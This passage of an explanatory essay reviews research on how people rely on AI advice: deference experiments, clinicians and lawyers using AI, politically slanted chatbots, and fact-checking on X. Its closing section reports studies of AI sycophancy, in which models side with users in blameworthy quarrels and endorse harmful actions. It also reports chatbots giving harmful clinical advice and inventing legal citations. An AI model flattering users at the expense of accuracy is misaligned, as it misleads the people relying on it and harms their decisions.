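Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, it cut their requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised their share of right answers from 11% to 16%. But unpaid people with no AI got 28% right, so payment made up for less than a third of the accuracy lost with AI. In Studies 2 and 4, it made up for slightly more than a third. Participants in Study 4 couldn't avoid the advice, so they must have improved by overruling it more often.

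Payment made people slightly more likely to say "I don't know", by a similar amount with or without AI, but in Study 2 it had no reliable effect. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted the increase but expected it to be smaller when AI was available.

Payment may not have done more because participants overestimated the AI, which made answering seem worthwhile. Among unpaid participants in Study 2, average confidence on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Under the ten-cent rule, answering pays only if a person is more than 50% sure. Paid participants with AI were 73.5% sure on average, so by their own estimate they would gain nearly five cents a question by answering. In fact, they got 17% of the questions right and declined 2%, losing about six cents a question.

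Participants without AI weren't especially cautious either. When paid, they declined just 21% of the questions, even though they were only 37.7% sure on average. They still did better than the participants with AI, some of whom must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. They had probably used chatbots that are right much more often, and nobody told them that this one was failing. When the researchers tried the questions on three newer commercial models, all three failed the question about Monica's car but often got the others right. Having a good reference source should also make people say "I don't know" less often. The participants' mistake was to extend their general trust in chatbots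 to a subject on which this one was almost always wrong. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

### What the 73% and the 80% measure

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They ran three experiments and pooled the results with a small online replication, for 1,372 participants in all. The tasks came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known example, five nurses take five minutes to measure the blood pressure of five patients, and the question is how long ten nurses would take with ten patients. Many people say ten minutes, but the answer is five.

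Participants could consult GPT-4o on each puzzle or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with the same confidence. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with AI were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although the AI was wrong about half the time.

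Press accounts give different figures for how often people followed the wrong answers. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* gives 80%, while the Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* gives 73.2%. Both figures come from the paper. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Over all the experiments, including the conditions with time pressure and payment, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

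Both figures overstate how often people believe wrong AI answers. In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on only 53% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles. Many would have made the same mistake anyway, because the AI gave the answer that comes to mind first. The fall in right answers, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm. If the chat made no difference to people who left it closed, this fall amounts to about 27 right answers lost for every 100 times someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer. Some people who followed the AI may have thought about its answer and found it convincing, which isn't surrender.

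In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 draw for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Others got neither payment nor feedback.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
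| Puzzles solved when the AI was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved when the AI was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, without making them reject more of the right advice. So people got better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just becoming more suspicious of the AI. They still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

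Shaw and Nave always gave pay and feedback together, so their experiment can't show how much either contributed. Feedback probably caused much of the effect, since it made Jones and colleagues' students rely less on an adviser that kept being wrong. It also teaches people that the puzzles are tricky. Anyone who learns that "ten minutes" was wrong will look harder at the next easy answer, whether it is a chatbot's or their own. That would explain why people also improved so much on the puzzle they solved without AI.

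### When deferring to an AI is reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their own figures support this. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than a good commercial chatbot would be on such puzzles. Yet in the first experiment, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for those without it. If people had used other AIs in the same way, one that was right only about 36% of the time would have left them no worse off, and one that was right 90% of the time would have raised their score to about 67%. In the third experiment, people with pay and feedback were better at solving the puzzles on their own, so an AI would have needed to be right about 53% of the time to leave them no worse off.

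Deferring can make sense even for someone who would do better alone. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, weigh effort against possible harm, as a calibrated user does when deciding whether to check, but they allow for the person's own answer being wrong too. Let $P_{AI}$ be the chance that the AI is right and $P_H$ the chance that the person would be right after working on the question. Let $\lambda$ be the cost of that work, $\gamma$ the reward for being right and $\beta$ the loss from being wrong. A right answer is then worth $\gamma + \beta$ more than a wrong one, and the person does at least as well by accepting the AI's answer when

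$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose the man would be right 99% of the time if he looked up the answer, and the chatbot is right 95% of the time. Looking it up takes effort he values at $1. If a mistake would cost him $10, he should accept any adviser that is right at least 89% of the time, so he can take the chatbot's word. If a mistake would cost him $1,000, the threshold rises to 98.9%, so he should look up the answer.

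As the stakes grow, the effort of working out an answer matters less, until people should simply follow whichever is more accurate, their own judgment or the AI's. Higher stakes therefore correct only deference meant to save effort. The confidence ratings in Marcoccia and colleagues' second study suggest that many participants instead deferred because they overrated the AI.

Holstein and colleagues tested paying people for their own effort. They asked 180 participants to classify 30 distorted photographs with the help of an AI that showed how confident it was. One group earned six pence for every right answer, however they reached it. Another earned three pence, plus three more whenever they solved a photograph themselves. A third group's bonus was six pence, but it applied only where the AI's confidence was low. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved results, while the bonus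 on every photograph encouraged people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy. A targeted bonus works only if somebody knows which answers to doubt, and chatbot users seldom have a reliable confidence score to go by.

The formula also assumes that people either accept the AI's answer or work out their own, but they often know something relevant already. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that the word of a more accurate authority should count as one reason among others rather than replace a person's own reasons.

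Suppose an AI that is right 90% of the time disagrees with a well-calibrated person on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. If the person is 70% sure, the AI's answer has a 79% chance of being right, so the person should switch, though with less confidence than the AI's record alone would justify. If the person is 95% sure, the AI's answer has only a 32% chance of being right, and the person should keep their own. So a man who clearly remembers that the box says eight tablets a day shouldn't take twelve because a usually reliable chatbot tells him to.

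Relying on a usually accurate AI is reasonable for most everyday questions, unless the person has good evidence against the answer or an easy check could prevent a serious mistake.

### Would larger sums change the result?

A payment of ten or twenty cents may not motivate people much. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested much larger sums on 1,236 students in Nairobi, who answered reasoning questions without AI. Some could earn a bonus of about $1.30, and others about $130, more than the median student's monthly income. Students spent no longer on questions with the small bonus than on unpaid ones, but about 40% longer on questions with the large one. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shaw and Nave also used, the large bonus raised the share of right answers from 38% to about 48%. It didn't reliably improve answers on the other tasks, such as judging how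 likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram.

Enke and colleagues suggest that people can catch a tempting wrong answer just by stopping to think, but that harder problems require an understanding they can't get through effort alone. If so, motivation helps unusually much on the task Shaw and Nave chose. People may be less able to correct an AI about medicine or pensions, however much they care.

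Experiments on whether bonuses reduce over-reliance on AI have also had mixed results. Earlier, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that larger payments reduced it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on items the AI got wrong, but it didn't significantly reduce over-reliance among raters who had the AI's help.

In another way, these experiments probably understate how careful people are in serious matters. The Nairobi students could be more careful only by thinking harder, but a patient can phone a pharmacist and an investor can ask for a second opinion. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants consulted other sources, so a participant who rejected the AI's answer may have checked elsewhere or guessed.

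Participants also knew exactly what each mistake would cost, which people asking for advice often don't. A man who believes that six grams is a normal dose doesn't know that he is risking his liver, and someone whose chatbot has wrongly called an investment safe will see little need for a second opinion. Experiments with small payments can show that some people rely on AI to save effort and will stop when they are paid to be accurate, but not how people behave when the wrong answer also makes the decision seem less risky than it is.

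### Doctors and lawyers

Professionals usually know what is at stake and have more knowledge to check the advice against. The best field evidence from 2026 comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which examined consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians there could press a button to have GPT-4o comment on their patient notes. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations, held from July to September 2024, and compared the notes before and after the AI's advice.

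The panel judged that 115 of the AI's responses contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians adopted this advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, or 58% altogether. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients who had been harmed as a result.

Inertia may explain much of clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice in this comparison. In 62% of consultations, clinicians changed nothing after reading the AI's comments. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the cases that the panel had marked as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, whereas acting on beneficial advice meant changing the notes. The study also had no control group and relied on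 the panel's judgement, and one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

Clinicians also often ignored good advice. In 362 consultations, the AI offered helpful guidance about a risk in the original notes but the clinician carried on as before, compared with 67 cases in which they adopted harmful advice. This supports Mercier's view that people err more by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information, at least among trained people who have already formed an opinion. In a parallel study, the clinicians said they lost confidence in the tool when its advice didn't suit local conditions. So they did trust it less after mistakes, but this didn't help them tell its good advice from its bad.

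*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested more directly how well physicians tell good advice from bad. Physicians answered medical questions with and without an AI's help, giving 736 pairs of answers. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer 64.6% of the time.

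Citations made physicians more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, according to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. When physicians judged that a cited source supported the AI's answer, they adopted 77% of its corrections and resisted 35% of its wrong answers. When they judged that no source supported it, they adopted 34% of its corrections and resisted 92% of its wrong answers. Because the physicians made these judgments, some may have judged a source more generously when the answer had already convinced them.

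AI doesn't always influence medical decisions this clearly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared physicians' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes on patients who hadn't. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart. That makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the test could easily have missed an occasional bad suggestion that a physician accepted.

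Lawyers can face fines or referral to the bar for citing cases that don't exist, and checking whether a case exists usually takes a few minutes. Yet *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving false or invented material from AI, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool made by Westlaw, a legal research service, without checking them.

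These figures don't show whether lawyers are becoming less careful, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many errors lawyers catch before filing. The tracker also includes people who represent themselves, who may have a lot at stake but don't know how to check a citation. The cases do show that some people fail to check even when the penalty is serious and checking is quick. Some of them probably thought nobody would look, and heavier fines might make them more careful. Others were probably sure the tool was right, and fines will do little to make them check until a judge or an opposing lawyer finds the error.

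## Do people choose an AI that shares their politics, and believe only that one?

The lawyers who filed invented cases presumably wanted real ones, but on political questions people often want a particular answer, and they can now pick an AI adviser that seems likely to give it. Elon Musk has promoted Grok, the chatbot on his social network X, as a remedy for the "woke" bias he sees in its rivals. But people who choose a chatbot that shares their politics may still believe answers from one that doesn't.

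### Do chatbots take sides?

Avoiding a slanted adviser may be good judgement if the slant is real. Chatbots have historically leaned liberal, sometimes deliberately, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. In a test published shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Even in heavily Republican districts, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67.

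Convovo used the developer interface, and OpenAI replied that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps refused to choose. Parikh later got them to choose with simple prompts, and their picks largely matched the earlier ones, according to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, a Ukrainian account of the study. Forcing a choice also exaggerates a model's lean, because a model with a mild preference for one party can name that party nearly every time.

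Slant can also appear where nobody asks for a recommendation. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Musk's AI company generates with its own model. Nine in ten of Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans read as if a more conservative author had written them, compared with only about half of its biographies of Democrats. This shows that the two encyclopedias differ, but not which is fairer.

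A chatbot's political lean can also change quickly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares how two versions of Grok answered questions about abortion from a user presented as strongly liberal. Among answers that took a position, the average score on the paper's scale was 9.2 for Grok 3 in February 2026 and 4.4 for Grok 4.3 in July. The averages are based on only 34 and 44 answers, but such a large drop suggests that a user who had worked out Grok's views in February could have been wrong about them by July.

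A political lean does not make an adviser wrong about facts. A chatbot that would choose the Democrat in every race can still be right that the importer pays the steel tariff.

### Choosing between a left-wing and a right-wing chatbot

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched mainly left-leaning news outlets and the other mainly right-leaning ones, and each had hidden instructions to express the matching political outlook. Both began every first answer with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cited fact-checkers such as Snopes where they could. The researchers showed participants example sources for each bot, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but didn't tell them outright that the bots were political.

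In their Study 2, 293 American adults chose one of the bots and used it to check eight political headlines. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning bot, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. Liberals were therefore much more likely than conservatives to choose the bot that shared their politics.

These figures probably overstate how much people want a political ally. Participants could choose only between two partisan bots, with no neutral option. Some people may also have avoided Breitbart because they thought it inaccurate, regardless of its politics. The left-leaning bot was slightly more accurate, labelling between 88% and 91% of headlines correctly, compared with 80% to 91% for the right-leaning bot. Conservatives who chose their own side's bot therefore got slightly less accurate labels, but they weren't told this when they chose.

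People often prefer a neutral answer when they can get one. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed 10,000 Americans AI answers to political questions. The participants liked neutral answers even more than answers that matched their party, according to Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, in Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*. Rating an answer isn't the same as choosing an adviser, and people may overstate in a survey how much they like neutrality, though they had little reason to pretend in this kind of comparison.

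Outside the laboratory, too, there is little sign that people choose chatbots by party. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of US adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 8% Grok. Even if every Grok user had picked it for its politics, they would make up less than a tenth of adults. Most people probably choose a chatbot because it is well known, free or already on their phone. A chatbot can also please many users by flattering them, without taking political sides.

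Opinions of AI companies, however, are dividing by party. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. GPT's answers to Convovo make it unlikely that Republicans warmed to OpenAI because its models favour their candidates. Axios notes that the White House changed hands in between, so the gap may have more to do with the companies' political allies than with what their chatbots say.

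Choosing an adviser who shares one's politics can also be sensible. If the man with the bad back wants to know which candidate fits his priorities, an adviser with the same priorities has no reason to steer him elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which political distortion shrinks when a user's preferences and prior beliefs coincide. Distortion matters most when the two diverge, as for someone who likes tariffs but suspects that tariffs raise prices at home. By this reasoning, an adviser that agrees with a user on everything does less harm than worries about echo chambers suggest, because that user's opinion had less room to move.

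### Believing the other side's chatbot

In He and colleagues' Study 1, 412 adults used both bots. They first rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 (complete distrust) to 5 (complete trust). Four headlines were true and four were false, and two of each favoured Democrats. Participants then checked four headlines with one bot and four with the other, in random order, and rated each headline again after asking at least one question about it. The table gives the average change in trust in both studies.

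| Headline | Bot's verdict | Study 1 (used both bots) | Study 2 (chose one bot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about a point, as much as it rose when the bot correctly called a true headline true. Wrong verdicts on false headlines misled people slightly less. A verdict of "true" raised trust in a false headline by only about half as much as in a true one in Study 1, and by a quarter as much in Study 2, perhaps because people compared the headline with what they already knew. But a verdict of "false" lowered their trust whether or not it was right.

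Wrong verdicts were uncommon, so their averages come from far fewer ratings than the other averages. The bots also probably made their mistakes on headlines that participants found harder to judge.

Whether the bot shared people's politics made little difference. He and colleagues compared sets of ratings on a scale where 0 means that neither set tends to be higher and 1 means that every rating in one set exceeds every rating in the other. For true headlines in Study 1, the gap between trust before and after a correct verdict scored 0.47, while the gap between people using a bot that matched their politics and people using an opposing one scored 0.11. For false headlines that the bots correctly debunked, the match had no detectable effect.

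The exception was true headlines that favoured the other party. Participants' trust rose less when a bot they saw as politically distant rated one of these headlines true than when a more moderate-seeming bot did. The bots' politics made no significant difference for true headlines closer to participants' own views.

So liberals who would have avoided the Fox News bot if given the choice still mostly believed it when they had to use it. Other experiments suggest that people listen to a chatbot from the other side. Political Wire's *Chatbots more effective at swaying voters than ads* (2025) quotes a report that politically biased chatbots moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the opposing party's presidential candidates more effectively than political advertisements did. People may even find it easier to hear out a machine than a person. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan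 Animosity* (2026) reports that partisans are more willing to talk with an AI that plays a political opponent than with a human opponent.

He and colleagues' result has two important limits. Participants had to question the bot before they could rate a headline again, whereas in ordinary life a conservative can close the window when a chatbot quotes Mother Jones. Both bots also cited professional fact-checkers, as instructed, which kept their verdicts accurate and may have made them seem less partisan. A chatbot without those instructions can do much worse. He and colleagues note that in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an early ChatGPT called true headlines true only 15% of the time. People who believe a chatbot regardless of its politics are exposed to such errors.

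### Asking Grok in front of everyone

On X, anyone can bring an AI into a public conversation by tagging its account under a post, often with the words "is this true?". Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected every English-language post they could identify that asked Grok or Perplexity for a fact-check between February and September 2025. They found 1,671,841 requests, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

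People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. If the politics of each bot's users only reflected who uses X, both groups should have leaned the same way, so users seem to have sorted themselves by politics to some extent. But they weren't randomly assigned to bots, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age or interest in technology.

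Supporters of both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, so Republicans weren't only testing their opponents. Both bots were also more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. A Republican who asks Grok about a Republican's post may sincerely doubt it or may hope for a confirmation to show others. The logs don't show which motive a user had.

The answer people got often depended on which bot they asked. On posts that both bots rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6% of the time, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other false. Renault and colleagues also had human fact-checkers rate 100 posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. That 64.0% is the sensible benchmark, because a bot can't agree with the fact-checkers much more often than they agree with one another. Versions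 of Grok that the researchers used through the developer interface came close enough to 64% that the difference could have been chance.

The revised version of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, September 2026) counts 1,555,275 requests and compares verdicts on 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of them, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%.

Wack and Warren compared Grok and Perplexity on 600 requests from early 2026. When both gave a clear verdict, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Someone who switched between them for political reasons would therefore usually have received the same answer to these requests. The bots differed more on posts that mixed truth and error, which are common in politics.

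These requests are public, unlike most questions to a chatbot, so people can use them to show which side they are on. They can tag Grok under an opponent's post to embarrass the opponent, for example. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify nearly 48,000 requests and found that 24.4% were rhetorical or contained no question. Some of these users were mocking whoever had written the post, but about three-quarters of all requests looked sincere. Grok called 51.4% of posts true when it gave a clear verdict, so the mockers couldn't count on it to take their side.

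In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with the bot from spring 2025 and found that 76.8% of users in the sample had asked it only once. Of the requests, 17.8% asked it to verify something, 12.5% sought its opinion or support in a debate, and 9.9% were jokes. Someone who asks only once can't learn from experience how reliable Grok is and has to rely on its reputation.

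An AI's political reputation affects whether people believe it as well as whether they choose it. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in a preregistered survey experiment. The fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional ones do in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

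This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that a bot's politics hardly mattered. Their bots expressed political views and cited partisan outlets but, unlike Grok, had no famous name or owner. A bot's reputation may therefore affect belief more than any slant in its answers. Researchers can test this by changing the reputation while keeping the chatbot the same.

### Telling people that ChatGPT is against them

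DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing and that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) over three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' consensus as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

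Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. A control group read nothing about bias. A second group read a general notice that no AI system is perfectly neutral. In the third group, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data contained a lot of left-leaning material, and Democrats read that it contained a lot of right-leaning material. The fourth group read a stronger version that added facts about Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. Both donations were real, but each side read about only one of them.

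| Before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0 to 4 scale) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 1.20 |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 |
| Stronger warning, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%), and the milder one reduced it by 23%. The general notice had no detectable effect. In the control group, 34.4% of participants abandoned their misconception altogether, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning. Participants who had just read that ChatGPT favoured their opponents were still persuaded more than 70% as much as the control group.

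Strong partisans reacted to the warnings no more than weak ones, and people who trusted AI reacted about as much as people who didn't. The effect looked somewhat larger among Democrats, but that could easily be chance. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, and the warnings largely closed this gap.

Participants who read the stronger warning were also less willing to use ChatGPT in future to challenge their own opinions. Someone who doubts an adviser after one conversation may never use it again, and so never learn whether the doubt was justified.

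DiGiuseppe and Robison had an AI model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued more and which was more dismissive. People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but they were no more dismissive. The researchers see this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which people defend beliefs that fit their loyalties. But Sperber and colleagues' theory also predicts that people will argue more with a speaker they distrust.

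Arguing with a chatbot can also improve people's judgement. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of politically diverse versions of GPT-4o. Participants performed better and showed less bias with partisan assistants than with neutral ones, especially when they met opposing views. They still gave the partisan assistants too little credit and the neutral ones too much. People may therefore benefit more from an adviser they doubt than from one they accept without thinking.

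DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants didn't benefit in this way. ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' view, so resisting it left more people with a mistaken belief. Warnings of this kind are already common in American politics. *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026), an opinion piece, criticises Vice President JD Vance for saying that the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. A voter who hears this often enough may treat a chatbot's correct answers as propaganda.

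### Discounting for bias, or for allegiance

People can doubt an adviser from the other side for two reasons. They may discount for bias, giving less weight to an answer that the adviser's slant would lead it to give even if the answer were false. Or they may discount for allegiance, giving less weight to anything it says because the adviser belongs to the other side.

The difference shows when a slanted adviser says something that hurts its own case. Suppose the man thinks foreigners and importers are equally likely to be the ones paying the steel tariff. A neutral chatbot would give him the right answer 90% of the time. A chatbot that favours tariffs would lean towards saying that foreigners pay. If foreigners did pay, it would say so 98% of the time. If importers paid, it would say so 60% of the time and name foreigners the other 40%.

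If the pro-tariff chatbot says that foreigners pay, there is a 71% chance that it is right (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.40)). If it says that importers pay, there is a 97% chance (0.60 / (0.60 + 0.02)). This second answer is better evidence than the neutral chatbot's answer, because the pro-tariff chatbot would hardly ever say that importers pay if it weren't true.

| Adviser, and how the man treats it | How sure he is if it says foreigners pay | How sure he is if it says importers pay |
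|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 90% |
| Favours tariffs, and he discounts for bias | 71% | 97% |
| Favours tariffs, but he knows only how often it is right | 79% | 79% |
| Favours tariffs, and he discounts for allegiance | 60% | 60% |

The 60% figure is only an example of a discount larger than the adviser's record justifies. Someone who knows the record but not the direction of the slant also treats both answers alike, and reasonably so. Treating them alike therefore isn't enough to show loyalty.

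DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment partly tests whether people discount for an AI's political bias, because some participants held a misconception more typical of the other party. Warnings about ChatGPT's bias made people harder to persuade whether or not the misconception fitted their own party. If people discounted for bias, the warnings should have made some of them easier to persuade. For example, a Republican who believes in rent control and has read that ChatGPT leans left should be more convinced when it argues that rent control harms the housing supply, because it is arguing against its supposed side.

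That result points towards allegiance, but it isn't conclusive. Participants may not have known which side usually supports rent control, or they may have taken the warning to mean that ChatGPT was generally unreliable. Splitting the sample also left fewer people in each group, so the study could have missed a modest difference between them.

The one exception in He and colleagues' study looks more like discounting for bias. People doubted a politically distant bot mainly when it confirmed news that favoured the other party, which is when a biased adviser has a motive to confirm it. But such news is usually unwelcome too, and a loyal partisan might use the bot's politics as an excuse to ignore it. People who really discount for bias should also doubt their own side's bot when it confirms good news for their side. There was no clear sign that they did, since trust in headlines close to participants'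 own views rose by similar amounts whichever bot confirmed them.

A partisan may also have misjudged which adviser is better, as Democrats did in Zhang and Rand's experiment, and to an observer this mistake looks like political loyalty.

### Experiments that could separate them

The most useful addition to DiGiuseppe and Robison's design would be a group who read that ChatGPT favours their own party. A Republican who distrusts any biased source would then become more sceptical when ChatGPT argued for a typically Republican position, while one who distrusts only bias towards the other party would become easier to persuade. The study had no such group, so its results can't show which of these reactions is more common.

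Another useful change would be to have the AI argue for false claims with half of the participants. ChatGPT stuck to the consensus of economists throughout, so every participant who resisted it was rejecting the answer the researchers counted as correct. A warning helps people judge arguments if it protects them mainly against false claims. If it reduces the influence of true and false claims equally, it only makes people harder to persuade, and whether that helps them depends on how often the AI is right.

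Researchers could also vary the AI's political side separately from what it says. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, and others to one from the opposing party that agreed. The experiment measured participants' feelings about the parties and how far apart they thought the parties were, not whether they judged the chatbot's claims correctly. A version with factual claims could show whether people find an opposing party's chatbot more credible when it concedes a point.

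The clearest test of loyalty would be to show participants an AI's record of right and wrong answers. They could see an AI with the other party's label answer 20 checkable questions correctly before it gave advice on a new one. If they had doubted it because they misjudged its reliability, their doubts should shrink, as people's doubts did when Zhang and Rand showed them that the other party had performed better. If the doubts persisted despite a good record and payment for accuracy, they would be hard to explain except by loyalty. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants each had a single conversation with ChatGPT and no outside evidence of whether it was right, so they saw no record that could have reduced their doubts.

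## Why do people come back to an AI that flatters them?

An AI's record of right answers can show whether it deserves trust about tariffs, but there is seldom such a record for advice about other people. Suppose the man with the bad back argues with his brother-in-law about the steel tariff, calls him an idiot in front of the children, and asks a chatbot whether he should apologise. If it replies that his frustration was understandable, he can't look up whether that is right. He may feel better and ask it again next time. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

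### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and others vote on who was at fault. Voters had blamed the writer in every post chosen. The third contained 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

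The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit quarrels and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. On average they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure seems to be in percentage points, because the Reddit posts were chosen so that the human rate was zero.

For the first and third sets, another AI model classified the answers, and the researchers counted only those that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model's endorsement rate for requests for advice is therefore based on about 885 of 3,027 answers. Counting the unclear answers in other ways didn't change the conclusion that the models endorse users far more than people do.

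Newer models still tend to side with the user. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. In each message, a user described a decision and said which option they were leaning toward. Every model gave more reasons for that option than against it, though this bias had not grown since 2024.

### One conversation with a flatterer

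Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The table compares people who got approval with people who got disapproval.

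| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply supposedly from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

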